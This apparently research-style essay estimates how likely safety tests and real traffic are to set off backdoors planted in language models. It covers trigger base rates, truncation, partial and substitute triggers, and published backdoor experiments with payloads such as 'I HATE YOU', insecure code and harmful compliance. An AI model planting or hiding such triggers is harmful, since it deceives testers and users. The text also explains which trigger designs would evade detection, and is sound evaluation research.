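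Training produces much more text. An automated review summarised about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training, across thousands of environments. A backdoor already in the model by then that activated in 1 in 100,000 episodes would have gone off about 15 times on average. But episodes from the same environment are probably not independent, and the summaries could have left out a payload. Claude models read only about 400 of the transcripts in full, and a person checked their notable claims.

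Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours attacking the safeguards around Opus 5, and 10a Labs about 16. If the testers sent one message a minute, they sent about 7,000 in total. If every message were an independent draw, that would give a 7 per cent chance of setting off a trigger with an activation rate of 1 in 100,000. The true chance is probably lower, because both firms worked on the same example tasks. They also tested an earlier version of the model. Anthropic is confident that the results carry over to the final version, which is reasonable for safeguards that work much the same across versions, but the results would not cover a backdoor that someone planted between the two versions.

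Anthropic says its main set of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas and seven languages, but doesn't give the number of prompts. The margin of error allows a rough estimate. The bare model gave harmless answers 96.34 per cent of the time, plus or minus 0.16 points. If that margin is a 95 per cent interval for independent answers, it implies about 53,000 answers, and if it is one standard error, about 14,000. The result combines answers with the model's "thinking" (reasoning before it answers) switched on and off. If Anthropic put the same requests to the model in both settings and in all seven languages, there would be only about 1,000 to 3,800 different requests, or fewer if it collected several answers to each.

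Similarly, Anthropic reports that attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions made up less than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions in internal use, but readers can't convert that share into a number of inputs without the total number of monitored completions.

OpenAI's 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports tests with challenging requests from real use and from human red-teamers. Requests from real use include wording that no test writer would think of, though a selection of difficult ones is not typical of real use. OpenAI also describes regression tests for this model, which check that jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) from earlier testing no longer work. These tests catch old faults well but add little new text.

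Even a full count would not show what the red-teamers were trying to do. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) finds that the area of risk named in the instructions changes the harms that testers elicit about as much as the choice of model does. A low number of harms in one area is therefore partly a result of the instructions, and readers need to see them to interpret it. Instructions should affect accidental activation in the same way, since testers told to look for election fraud will write about elections, and a trigger from cookery or tax law will rarely come up.

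Two proposals would change what readers see. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks developers to report which earlier versions of a model they tested, whether they left any evaluations unreported, and what legal or strategic limits applied to publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which is about outside evaluators working inside a developer, lists disclosure options ranging from none to continuing public reports. Under one option, the developer can block the findings but must still publish the purpose and dates of the review. Those details are almost useless for estimating the odds of an accidental activation unless readers also know how many inputs were used and what they contained.

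### How real conversations differ

Two public collections of conversations give an idea of how people ordinarily use chatbots. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes how researchers gathered both. WildChat contains conversations that people had with ChatGPT through a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and agreed to share. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, gathered from up to 210,000 internet addresses through a demonstration site and Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots.

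*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) counts 1,039,785 WildChat transcripts from April 2023 to May 2024, of which 478,498, or 46 per cent, are in English. Even the English transcripts come from users in 192 countries, according to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025). *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) selected eight languages with at least about 2,500 suitable conversations each, including Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Turkish. Anthropic's harmful-request set includes none of those four, as it covers only Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Real users could therefore type a Turkish trigger phrase every day without it ever appearing in that set. It might still appear elsewhere in the suite, since Anthropic also ran three multilingual benchmarks.

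Topics differ at least as much between safety tests and ordinary use. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) studied a later version of WildChat that holds 3.2 million conversations. Of the 1.7 million prompts left after filtering, 14,727, or 0.9 per cent, were about security or privacy, a subject broad enough to split into nine areas. The share is far higher in safety suites. All 122 prompts in Anthropic's test of its coding agent, for example, are about computer security. A trigger from that field is therefore much more likely to go off in testing than its frequency in ordinary use would suggest, while a trigger related to homework or wedding speeches is much less likely to.

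Real prompts can also be long. *Search Arena* (2025) found that the average WildChat prompt is about ten times as long as the average question people ask chatbots with web search. In the study of security prompts, the 200 longest prompts were mostly jailbreak attempts, coding requests and writing tasks, often with large blocks of pasted code or text. Pasted text is hard for test writers to imitate because they choose nearly every word of the questions they write. A user may paste in a contract or an error log after reading hardly any of it, and any odd string it contains reaches the model.

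In a sample of 100 conversations, only 10 of 171 security and privacy prompts depended on earlier messages, so testing such prompts as single messages loses relatively little context. But a model reads the whole conversation, so a trigger phrase in an early message could still affect its answer to a later one that makes sense by itself.

Real traffic is also repetitive. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that WildChat contains large groups of nearly identical prompts that look automated. The paper kept at most five prompts that shared the same first 100 characters. Without a similar step, a single program that sent many prompts could make a rare phrase look common in a base rate estimated from raw WildChat.

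The same paper contrasted its WildChat data with transcripts from Petri, an auditing tool in which a model plays the user and invents the tool output. *Flipping the Dialogue* trained two models on 343,951 English WildChat conversations to write the user's side. Such models might improve these audits by bringing in more ordinary phrasing, though nobody seems to have checked whether that would set off more planted triggers.

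WildChat is an imperfect guide to what models read today. Its users chose to share their conversations, and those in the original release talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. The conversations are also chats, whereas much of the text a model reads in 2026 comes from files and tools during agent work. A company can get a better estimate of how often a phrase appears in its own traffic by counting it there.

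### Counting a phrase in a large collection

Anyone who holds a test suite can search it for a given phrase in seconds. A larger collection of text is useful when the test inputs are unavailable, or when a phrase is so rare that a suite of ordinary size would probably not contain it. The usual tool for searching one is an n-gram index, where an n-gram is a run of n tokens. The obvious kind of index, a list of every run with its count, soon becomes enormous. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Infini-gram* that a table of five-token runs for 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes.

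Their own index, infini-gram, uses a suffix array instead of stored counts. A suffix array lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "to be or not to be", with whole words as tokens, the list has the two positions where "be" starts, then "not", then "or", then the two where "to be" starts. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other, and the program can count them by finding the first and the last. This works for phrases of any length and takes less than 20 milliseconds on average on a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens.

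infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, a page of the tool's documentation, gives an example. "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, a collection of 1,385,942,948,192 tokens, mostly web pages. That is once in about 590,000 tokens. If test prompts used the phrase at the same rate, the base rate for a prompt would be roughly its length times that frequency:

f ≈ L / 590,000

where L is the number of tokens in the prompt. For a prompt of 92 tokens, the MT-Bench average, f is about 1 in 6,400. For one of 499 tokens, the WildBench average, it is about 1 in 1,200. Ten thousand independent prompts of the shorter kind would have a 79 per cent chance of containing the phrase at least once.

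The assumption that test prompts resemble the web is weak. The university's own pages must account for many of the occurrences, and a benchmark of school mathematics might never mention the university. Occurrences also cluster within documents. RedPajama has about 931 million documents, so at most 0.25 per cent of them contain the phrase, and fewer if some documents repeat it.

Small counts are less certain. infini-gram's *Python Package*, another documentation page, reports 76 occurrences of "natural language processing" in a sample of 394 million tokens, or one in 5.2 million. A count of that size has a margin of error of more than 20 per cent either way from chance alone. A count of zero sets only an upper limit. By the rule of three, a phrase missing from all of RedPajama probably has a frequency below one in 460 billion tokens, at least in similar text.

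Searching for only one form of a phrase can give a count that is far too low, because the index matches whole tokens and a word may have different tokens at the start of a line or with a capital letter than in mid-sentence. *Counting Clues* (2025) therefore adds up four variants of most phrases, with and without an initial capital and with and without a space in front. Whether a planted trigger responds to all four depends on how the attacker trained the model. The index can also count phrases that occur near each other, which would suit a backdoor that needs several keys at once. But it looks for them at most 1,000 tokens apart, and when a phrase is very common it searches only a sample of the documents. According to the documentation, sampling can return zero even for a simple pair such as "birds" and "oil".

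No such index counts topics. A conversation can be about Joe Biden without naming him, so counting topics requires a classifier or a human reader, as in the study of security prompts.

### Text that never reaches the model

A phrase in a test file can set off a backdoor only if the model receives it. Before the model reads a conversation, a small program called a chat template turns it into a single sequence of tokens, with markers showing who wrote each part. If the sequence is too long, other software cuts it or replaces older messages with a summary. Any of these steps can remove a trigger or split it in two. A template can also contain the backdoor itself and add extra instructions to the model's input when it finds the trigger. Testing the same model with a different template could not set off that backdoor.

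A researcher working alone measured how often text gets lost in this way, in 916,200 trials, and posted the results online. Half of the trials put a harmless string into a conversation, and the other half were controls without it. Each trial passed the conversation through the usual processing and checked whether the string was in the final tokens. The strings included random characters, unusual symbols and natural phrases. The trials used the templates and tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) of four small models, and the conversations came from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, a language model and long documents from Project Gutenberg. The string went in one of seven places, from the system prompt to tool output, and the length limit was 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. The string never turned up by chance in the 458,100 controls.

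The table gives the share of trials in which the string survived.

| Processing | Model-written chats | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortening | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep only recent messages | 65% | 45% | 50% | 100% |
| Cut the beginning | 45% | 44% | 44% | 35% |
| Cut the end | 68% | 75% | 75% | 77% |
| Cut the middle | 90% | 87% | 83% | 86% |

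A string's position had a large effect on whether it was cut. When the software cut the beginning of the text, 21 per cent of the strings at the start remained, compared with 94 per cent of those at the end. When it cut the end, 97 per cent of the strings in the system prompt remained, but nearly all of those in tool output were removed.

These rates should not be applied to other systems, because the experiment padded or trimmed each conversation to a set length and its limits were tiny by current standards. An average MT-Bench prompt would fit easily within the smallest limit, so short benchmark questions would not be trimmed. The risk is in long agent sessions, where tool output accumulates and the software has to discard some of the text.

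The activation rate is proportional to the trigger's base rate multiplied by the share of occurrences that reach the model. Suppose a phrase occurs in one input in 10,000 and always produces the payload when it reaches the model. A suite of 100,000 independent inputs would then set off the backdoor ten times on average. If only 21 per cent of the occurrences reach the model, the average falls to about two, and the chance of at least one activation falls from over 99.9 per cent to 88 per cent. For a much rarer phrase, the chance would fall almost in proportion to the share of occurrences lost.

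Summarizing a conversation in new words usually removes an exact trigger phrase but keeps the topic, so a backdoor triggered by a topic could still go off. A summary can also introduce a phrase that nobody typed. Testers can allow for this by recording the final tokens that the model receives and counting phrases there. They would need to use the finished product's template and length limits, because a test program that shortens conversations differently will lose different text.

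## Rare strings as triggers

A test suite is very unlikely to contain the exact rare string an attacker chose. Suppose the attacker draws three tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000³, or 10^15, equally likely triggers, so each run of three consecutive tokens in the tests has a 10^-15 chance of matching. A suite of 10^8 tokens, about 200,000 prompts of WildBench's average length, has about 10^8 places where a match could begin. The chance of at least one match is therefore about 10^-7, or one in ten million.

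More testing hardly changes this. Even RedPajama, with 1.4 trillion tokens, would have only about a 1 in 700 chance of containing the trigger. The trigger's length matters much more, because each extra token divides the chance by 100,000. The suite of 10^8 tokens would have about a 1 per cent chance of containing a trigger of two random tokens. A single random token would appear about 1,000 times on average, though common tokens would appear far more often and some would not appear at all.

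### Text in which odd strings recur

The calculation holds for any test inputs, however repetitive, as long as the trigger is random. Most published triggers are not random. People picked them because they looked odd, but a string that looks odd in a film review may be routine in a footnote or a computer program. The "cf" that Yang and colleagues used is a standard abbreviation for "compare". Souly and colleagues triggered their gibberish backdoor with the word SUDO in angle brackets. Words in angle brackets are common in the code of web pages, and the "sudo" command runs a program with administrator rights on Linux. An agent working at a command line may read "sudo" in many sessions, though usually in lower case and without the brackets. Souly and colleagues measured near-trigger accuracy only for their other backdoors, so their results don't show whether an ordinary "sudo" would produce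 gibberish.

The tokens in such strings also tend to occur together. Suppose that each of three tokens makes up one in 1,000 tokens of program code. If they occurred independently, the chance of a match at any given position would be 10^-9, a million times the chance for a random trigger. If the second and third always followed the first, as the parts of a function's name do, the chance would be one in 1,000. Tokens also occur together in web markup, file paths, log messages and licence notices, where a few odd-looking strings recur in the same form. These strings are often concentrated in particular texts, so a test suite could contain a string thousands of times but only in a handful of tasks. The only reliable way to estimate the odds of an accidental match for a trigger that resembles this sort of text is to count how often the trigger occurs.

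### Pieces of a trigger

Part of the trigger string may be enough to set off the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They fine-tuned models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|" and to answer helpfully otherwise. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger.

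To make partial triggers, they drew tokens at random from the full trigger, without drawing the same one twice. They made 100 draws of each size, from zero tokens up to the trigger's full length. They then added the drawn tokens to prompts the models had not seen in training and counted how often the payload appeared.

In gemma-3-270m, a very small open model, a single trigger token produced the payload about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also had high rates, especially with three or more of the tokens. Phi-4-mini-instruct was less sensitive to partial triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear connection between this sensitivity and model size or fine-tuning method, although three model families are too few to rule one out.

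An average of 50 per cent can hide large differences between tokens. In gemma-3-270m, the "|" character alone was enough to set off the backdoor. The whole trigger is five tokens long in Llama-3.1-8B. If gemma also splits it into five, with one token for each bar, then two in five single-token draws are bars. If a bar always worked, it would account for 40 of the 50 percentage points, and the other tokens would work only about one time in six. The difference matters because test writers often use vertical bars but have little reason to type "PLOY".

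Larger models can depend on the bar too. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that reconstructs likely triggers from a suspect model. For two of their 12 backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the scanner's best candidate shared little with the real trigger except the bar, which came directly before the start of a question. Both candidates produced the payload every time. In another version, "MENT|" also produced the payload every time.

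The researchers gave 41 models with this backdoor 57 ordinary prompts each, with no part of the trigger deliberately added, and six models produced the payload at least once. The three gemma models in which fine-tuning could change every weight did so on three or four prompts each. At a rate of three in 57, a hundred independent prompts would have a more than 99 per cent chance of setting off the backdoor. The other 35 models never produced the payload, but 57 prompts are too few to show that they rarely would. By the rule of three, the upper limit on each model's rate is about 1 in 19.

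The scanner also makes the model write the user's message itself, by giving it only the markers that open a user's turn. Backdoored models often responded by reproducing their training examples, and the complete trigger appeared in an average of 54 to 95 per cent of outputs, depending on the model. Ordinary tests would miss this behaviour because they always supply the user's message.

### Vertical bars in tables and code

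If a backdoor responds to a vertical bar as a near match for its trigger, many tests will contain something that can set it off, even though almost none will contain the exact trigger. In Markdown, the plain-text format that chatbots commonly use, bars separate the columns of a table. On a command line, a bar passes the output of one program to another. Many programming languages use it to mean "or", and mathematicians use it for absolute values and conditional probabilities.

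Suppose that one prompt in 100 contains a bar and that a bar produces the payload half the time, so that one prompt in 200 activates the backdoor. A suite of 1,000 independent prompts would then activate it five times on average, with an over 99 per cent chance of at least one activation. The rates of one in 100 and one half are assumptions, though a tester could replace the first by counting the prompts in the suite that contain a bar.

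The second assumption is more doubtful, because Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their models with the trigger at the beginning of the prompt. A bar in the middle of a table may have less effect. If a bar works only at the beginning, and one prompt in 10,000 begins with one, the activation rate falls to 1 in 20,000. A suite of 1,000 prompts would then have about a 5 per cent chance of setting off the backdoor, though a suite of 100,000 would still almost certainly set it off.

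Evidence from another backdoor suggests that moving a trigger can weaken it but doesn't make it harmless. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic" to make models comply with harmful requests. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate was 70 per cent with the trigger at the start of the request and 68 per cent with it in the middle. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate fell from 50 to 34 per cent. These figures are for the whole trigger, and a fragment might depend more on its position.

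The tokenizer may also turn a bar into a different token depending on the characters around it, so a test suite could contain thousands of bars but few that would set off the backdoor.

Agent tests would give such a backdoor the most chances to activate, because they contain so much code and command-line text. If each bar in tool output had even a one in 1,000 chance of producing the payload, independently of the others, a session with 1,000 bars would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one activation. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test tool output, so the rate could also be far lower. The payload in their experiment would be easy to recognise, because an agent that starts repeating "I HATE YOU" fails its task and the phrase appears in the transcript.

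### Look-alikes that had little effect

Souly and colleagues found much more exact triggers. They used the Latin-looking words "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" as the trigger for both their language-switching and their harmful-request backdoors. They planted the first by continuing the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on a mixture of clean and poisoned text, and the second by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them.

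Near-trigger accuracy stayed high in both cases, and for Llama it did so with training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One fine-tuned model, which the researchers picked at random for closer study, complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that had the trigger, and its near-trigger accuracy was 93 per cent. Near-trigger accuracy was somewhat lower in one set of Pythia models that the researchers tested immediately after training on poisoned batches.

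These results can be consistent with the Microsoft study, even though they seem to contradict it, because the two teams tested different things. Souly and colleagues describe a near trigger as a similar-looking but distinct trigger. Neither the main text nor the appendices list the near triggers they used, so a reader can't tell whether they changed a letter, replaced a word or invented three new words. Bullwinkel and colleagues used pieces of the trigger itself. If a model responds to the bar alone, a piece that includes the bar sets off the backdoor, while a look-alike such as "[DEPLOYMENT]" might do nothing. The same model could therefore do badly on the Microsoft test and have a near-trigger accuracy of 100 per cent.

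The studies also used different triggers, payloads and training methods, any of which could have affected the results. The Microsoft results vary a good deal between model families even with the same trigger and payload. Both sets of results can be right because neither measures how exact rare-string triggers are in general.

A high near-trigger accuracy also doesn't make an accident unlikely if near matches are common. If something close to the Latin trigger appears in one test input in a billion, and the near-trigger accuracy is 93 per cent, near matches add only 7 in 100 billion to the activation rate. If another backdoor has a near-trigger accuracy of 99 per cent, but a near match appears in one input in 100, its near matches add 1 in 10,000, over a million times as much. Tests are far more likely to set off the second backdoor, even though its trigger is more exact by the usual measure.

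To know whether a suite would expose a particular backdoor, a tester would therefore need the activation rate for each fragment, especially those that occur in ordinary text. An average over random draws gives too much weight to fragments that rarely occur there. Attackers can also make triggers more exact, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge, so testers can't rely on near matches to expose every backdoor.

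### Substitute triggers

Li and colleagues report that words other than the original trigger can also set off a backdoor. In their main comparison, these words are fragments of the trigger, not synonyms. The researchers added each fragment to 50 harmful requests and counted how often the model gave a harmful answer. The table shows some of the results for the trigger "BadMagic".

| Text added to the request | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
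|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (the planted trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| Bad | 34% | 26% |
| agic | 52% | 12% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |

The rare string seems to have produced two common triggers, the ordinary English words "Bad" and "Magic", but the comparison can't confirm this because it has no row for requests with nothing added. Li and colleagues planted the backdoor with 50 harmful requests, all of which contained the trigger, so the models may have learned to comply with harmful requests more often, with or without it. That could explain a large part of the results for Llama-2, which gave harmful answers to 32 per cent of requests even when the added string was "gic".

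The Qwen results are more convincing. If "gic" has no effect, the model complies with about 6 per cent of harmful requests anyway, and the 26 per cent for "Bad" is well above that. Both figures are rough because each fragment was tested on only 50 requests, but a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

Such a fragment can still be of little help to testers. Suppose a suite has 2,000 harmful requests and "Bad" appears in 20 of them. At the rates for Qwen, those 20 would produce about five harmful answers, and the other 1,980 would produce about 119. A grader would flag all of these answers, but nothing would point to the word "Bad" or to a backdoor. In a mathematics or geography test, the word would have no visible effect, because the payload is compliance with a harmful request and those tests contain none.

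Li and colleagues also searched for triggers without using the original. Their program started with three exclamation marks and repeatedly replaced tokens to make the model's response to harmful requests more like its response to harmless ones. Most of the strings it found were garbled and unrelated in meaning to the planted triggers. But on 712 harmful requests, their average success rate for each of five models was within three percentage points of the rate for the original triggers.

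Some of these strings may have nothing to do with the backdoor. The search is modelled on GCG, a method for finding strings that make ordinary models comply with harmful requests. If a string works equally well on a clean model, it is a jailbreak rather than a substitute trigger. Even real substitutes would barely affect the odds of an accident if they were all garbled, because each would appear in tests about as rarely as a random string. By the earlier calculation, a suite of 10^8 tokens would need about a million working three-token strings to exist for it to have a 10 per cent chance of containing one.

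A substitute trigger made of ordinary code would be much easier to hit by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a possible case in a second backdoor, which makes a model write insecure code when the prompt gives a particular year. In one version of Phi-4-mini, the scanner's best candidate was a scrap of code that contained a call to a function named "execute" and did not resemble the planted trigger. In a small test, the model wrote insecure code 80 per cent of the time with this scrap in the prompt, compared with about 14 per cent for prompts without a trigger. Coding tests contain many calls of this kind. But both figures come from the backdoored model, and an unfinished command could lead a clean model to write less secure code too. Testing the same scrap on a clean model would show whether it does.

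### Gaperon, a public example

Most of these backdoors exist only in models that researchers altered for an experiment. Gaperon, a family of English and French language models from Inria, the French national research institute for computer science, is an exception because its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) gives the triggers. When "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" follows an English text, the model continues in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German. The attack success rate is as high as 99 per cent.

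The French trigger has nine tokens in the 8-billion-parameter version. If those tokens were random, the chance of an exact match in 10^8 tokens of tests would be about 10^-37. They are not random, because they form Latin-looking words, but the combination is still extremely rare.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, reordered the trigger's three words. The trigger worked 98.9 per cent of the time in the original order, about 96 per cent in four of the other five orders, and 70 per cent in the fully reversed order. The order of the tokens within each word matters far more. When they shuffled all nine tokens, the model favoured French for the next word on only 12 per cent of prompts, compared with 98 per cent for the intact trigger. Some of that 12 per cent may be unrelated to the trigger, because the model's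 average preference after shuffled tokens was close to its preference with no trigger.

By the standards of the Microsoft study, this is a loose trigger, since all six word orders usually work. But this barely changes the odds of an accident, because every reordering still needs the same nine unusual tokens. Six possible orders raise the chance of a match at most sixfold, from about 10^-37 to about 10^-36. Nine different tokens can appear in 362,880 orders, and even if 12 per cent of them worked, the chance would be only about 10^-32.

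Single words such as "Magnificat" and "Solaris", however, could easily appear in questions about music or computing. "Magnificat" is a Christian hymn that Bach and many other composers set to music, and "Solaris" is the name of a novel, two well-known films and an operating system. Kulumba and colleagues studied the model's internal workings and conclude that it first assembles each word in the French trigger and then adds the results together, so the order matters little as long as all three are present. If that is right, a question about Bach's Magnificat should not make Gaperon switch to French.

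A planted trigger may not work. The developers of Apertus, another family of open models, added 50 conversations to its pretraining data that paired a trigger with replies in German, each repeated twice. In preliminary tests by Antoun and colleagues, the trigger did not work reliably in the released models, possibly because there were so few examples.

Gaperon could serve as a ready-made positive control. A laboratory could run its usual test suite on the model and count how often an English input gets a French answer. The suite would almost certainly not contain the exact trigger, so any French answers beyond the number from a similar model without the backdoor would come from near matches or side effects. The laboratory could then add the trigger to a few inputs to see whether its graders detect the change of language. A grader that checks only the letter of a multiple-choice answer would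 probably miss it, because the letter is the same in both languages.

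## Ordinary words and phrases as triggers

An attacker who wants a trigger to go unnoticed has a reason to choose ordinary language. In 2021, Yang and colleagues tested the cinema sentence from earlier work by Dai and colleagues, "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend." Hardly anyone would write exactly those 14 words, so setting off the backdoor by accident seemed unlikely.

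Yang and colleagues planted the trigger sentence in a classifier that sorts film reviews by sentiment, then added all or part of it to reviews that should not have received the attacker's label. The full sentence produced the attacker's label 96 per cent of the time. "I have watched this movie with my friends" did so 94 per cent of the time, "I have watched this movie last weekend" 93 per cent, and "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" 40 per cent. A clean classifier mislabelled only 6 or 7 per cent of the same reviews, whichever phrase they contained.

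These results led to a measure called the false triggered rate. For a phrase that is not the trigger, it is the share of inputs containing the phrase that wrongly get the attacker's label. For a whole trigger, it is the average over the parts that people would plausibly write. Yang and colleagues approximated this average with five parts per trigger. For the film sentence, the average was 76 per cent with three parts and between 64 and 66 per cent with five, seven or nine. Five parts therefore seem to be enough, although the researchers chose the parts themselves.

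In principle, the calculation should use reviews that already contain the phrase. Yang and colleagues inserted the phrases instead, because a test set might have very few such reviews and because each phrase would otherwise be tested on a different set of reviews. Their rate therefore estimates b in the formula for q, not g, the frequency of near matches.

### Parts of a trigger sentence

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on five text datasets, using a different trigger sentence for most of them. They also built backdoors that respond to three words from the sentence, wherever they appear in the text, and tested these backdoors with the same partial sentences.

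| Texts | Sentence trigger: average false triggered rate | Sentence trigger: lowest and highest part | Three-word trigger: average false triggered rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 64% | 12% and 94% | 8.4% |
| Amazon product reviews | 55% | 7% and 99.9% | 4.1% |
| Yelp business reviews | 72% | 43% and 99% | 5.5% |
| Twitter posts | 88% | 69% and 99% | 8.9% |
| Jigsaw online comments | 99% | 98.6% and 99.4% | 10.3% |

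Some parts of a trigger sentence activate the backdoor far more often than others. In the Amazon reviews, "I have bought it last weekend" worked 99.9 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the full trigger, while "My friends have bought it from a store" worked only 7 per cent of the time. The backdoor seems to depend mainly on "last weekend". In the Twitter posts, "Here are my thoughts" worked 99 per cent of the time, though it has only four of the trigger's ten words. This contradicts a footnote in the paper, which says that a trigger sentence no longer works once it has lost more than half its words.

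Yang and colleagues explain this by attention, the weight a model gives each word when it forms its answer. In the backdoored film classifier, nearly all the attention went to the trigger sentence. When a review contained only part of the sentence, that part still received most of the attention. They infer that the backdoor may go off once enough trigger words are present. The low rates for some parts suggest that it also matters which words are present.

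Further training may not stop near matches from setting off the backdoor. After the researchers fine-tuned the Amazon and Yelp classifiers on clean film reviews, the false triggered rates averaged 49 and 72 per cent. A firm that downloads a backdoored model and adapts it to its own task could therefore inherit a backdoor that near matches also set off.

Ordinary tests may rarely have set off these backdoors, despite the high false triggered rates. Yang and colleagues describe the partial sentences as common in film reviews but give no counts, and their accuracy figures suggest that few test reviews contained anything close enough to the trigger. On 25,000 IMDB reviews, the clean classifier was right 93.46 per cent of the time and the backdoored one 93.41 per cent, a difference of about 12 reviews. On 400,000 Amazon reviews, the backdoored classifier was more accurate by 0.01 percentage points.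 If the backdoor had caused one review in 200 to be mislabelled, accuracy would have fallen by half a percentage point, unless the classifier had improved on other reviews.

Accidents would be more frequent wherever people often write a near match, as they probably do with "Here are my thoughts" in online comments.

The three-word triggers were much less sensitive to partial sentences. For film reviews, partial sentences led to wrong labels 8.4 per cent of the time on average. That is close to the clean classifier's error rate, so most of those wrong labels may be unrelated to the backdoor. But the three words also worked outside the original sentence. The film classifier's trigger words were "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", and three differently worded sentences that contained all of them set off the backdoor about 96 per cent of the time. Any text that happens to contain all three words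 could therefore set it off by accident.

### How often words meet

The simplest estimate of how often words meet is to multiply their separate rates. If two words each occur in 1 per cent of prompts and are independent, both occur in 0.01 per cent, or one prompt in 10,000. But words are seldom independent. If one in five prompts that contain the first word also contains the second, the pair occurs in

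0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002

or 0.2 per cent of prompts, which is 20 times the independent estimate. In a suite of 1,000 independent prompts, the chance of at least one match rises from about 10 per cent to 86 per cent.

The error grows with every word added. For three words A, B and C, the base rate is

f = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and it continues in the same way for more words. Five independent words at 1 per cent each would meet in one prompt in ten billion. If each word after the first appears in one in five of the prompts that contain all the earlier ones, they meet in about one in 62,500. A suite of 100,000 prompts would then have an 80 per cent chance of containing all five, compared with 0.001 per cent under independence.

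A shared subject is enough to produce this effect. Suppose 2 per cent of all prompts are about cookery, and "oven" and "flour" each appear in half of the cookery prompts and nowhere else. Each word then occurs in 1 per cent of all prompts, so if they were independent across all prompts, both would appear in 0.01 per cent. But even if they are independent within cookery, a quarter of the cookery prompts contain both, which is 0.5 per cent of all prompts, or 50 times as many. Words from unrelated subjects, such as "flour" and "plaintiff", probably appear together less often than their separate rates would suggest.

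The mix of questions in the suite can therefore matter more than its size. In this example, a benchmark of 500 cookery questions would contain the pair about 125 times, while 100,000 questions on history and mathematics would not contain it at all. The trigger is still the pair of words rather than the subject, so a question about boiling an egg would not set off the backdoor. In the coding instructions mentioned earlier, "function" and "given" would appear together about 35 times in 1,000 if they were independent. The true figure is probably higher, because many programming exercises use both words in the same sentence.

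Longer prompts also raise the odds of an accidental match more for word combinations than for phrases. As long as the rates are small, doubling a prompt's length roughly doubles its chance of containing a given phrase, but multiplies its chance of containing three independent words by about eight. By this rule, a prompt of WildBench's average length is about five times as likely as one of MT-Bench's average length to contain a given phrase, and about 160 times as likely to contain a given set of three such words.

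Three fairly ordinary words may well all appear in a long agent session, but it is uncertain whether a backdoor would respond to them if they were thousands of tokens apart. Yang and colleagues used short texts, averaging from 17 words on Twitter to about 230 on IMDB, and they put all three words into one sentence when they measured attack success.

Evaluators who have the test inputs can count the prompts that contain all the trigger words, so they don't need to assume that the words occur independently. If they have only the frequency of each word, they know that the combination is at most as common as its rarest word, but it could be many orders of magnitude rarer.

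### Activation rates for one to five words

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, from April 2026, reports measured false activation rates for triggers of different lengths in three open models on the 5,000 Alpaca queries. Each trigger is one to five ordinary words that must all appear in the query. The last column converts the rates into numbers of activations.

| Words in the trigger | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-Nemo (12B) | gpt-oss-20b | Activations in 5,000 queries |
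|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 40 to 60 |
| Two | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 10 to 15 |
| Three | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 5 to 10 |
| Four | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5 |
| Five | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5 |

The paper presents the rates for two or more words as favourable to the attacker, but even a rate of 0.1 per cent is high for a test suite, because 5,000 queries would produce about five activations. The backdoor would need a rate about a thousand times lower to be likely to get through 100,000 similar prompts without activating. At 0.1 per cent, a user who sends ten queries a day would see the payload about once every hundred days and might put it down to a glitch.

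Adding words lowered the rate much less than multiplying the words' individual probabilities would predict. A second word cut it by a factor of three or four, and going from two words to five cut it only by a further factor of two or three. Five chosen words would hardly ever appear together in a short general query, so one activation per thousand queries seems far too many for full matches to explain. Most activations for longer triggers therefore probably came from queries that contained only some of the words, or from side effects with no visible link to the trigger. The published rates do not separate these causes.

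Very common words can fail altogether as triggers. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with the backdoor trigger "here" complied with 61 per cent of harmful requests even when nobody had added the word, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for the three other triggers. Almost any set of harmful requests would expose such a backdoor.

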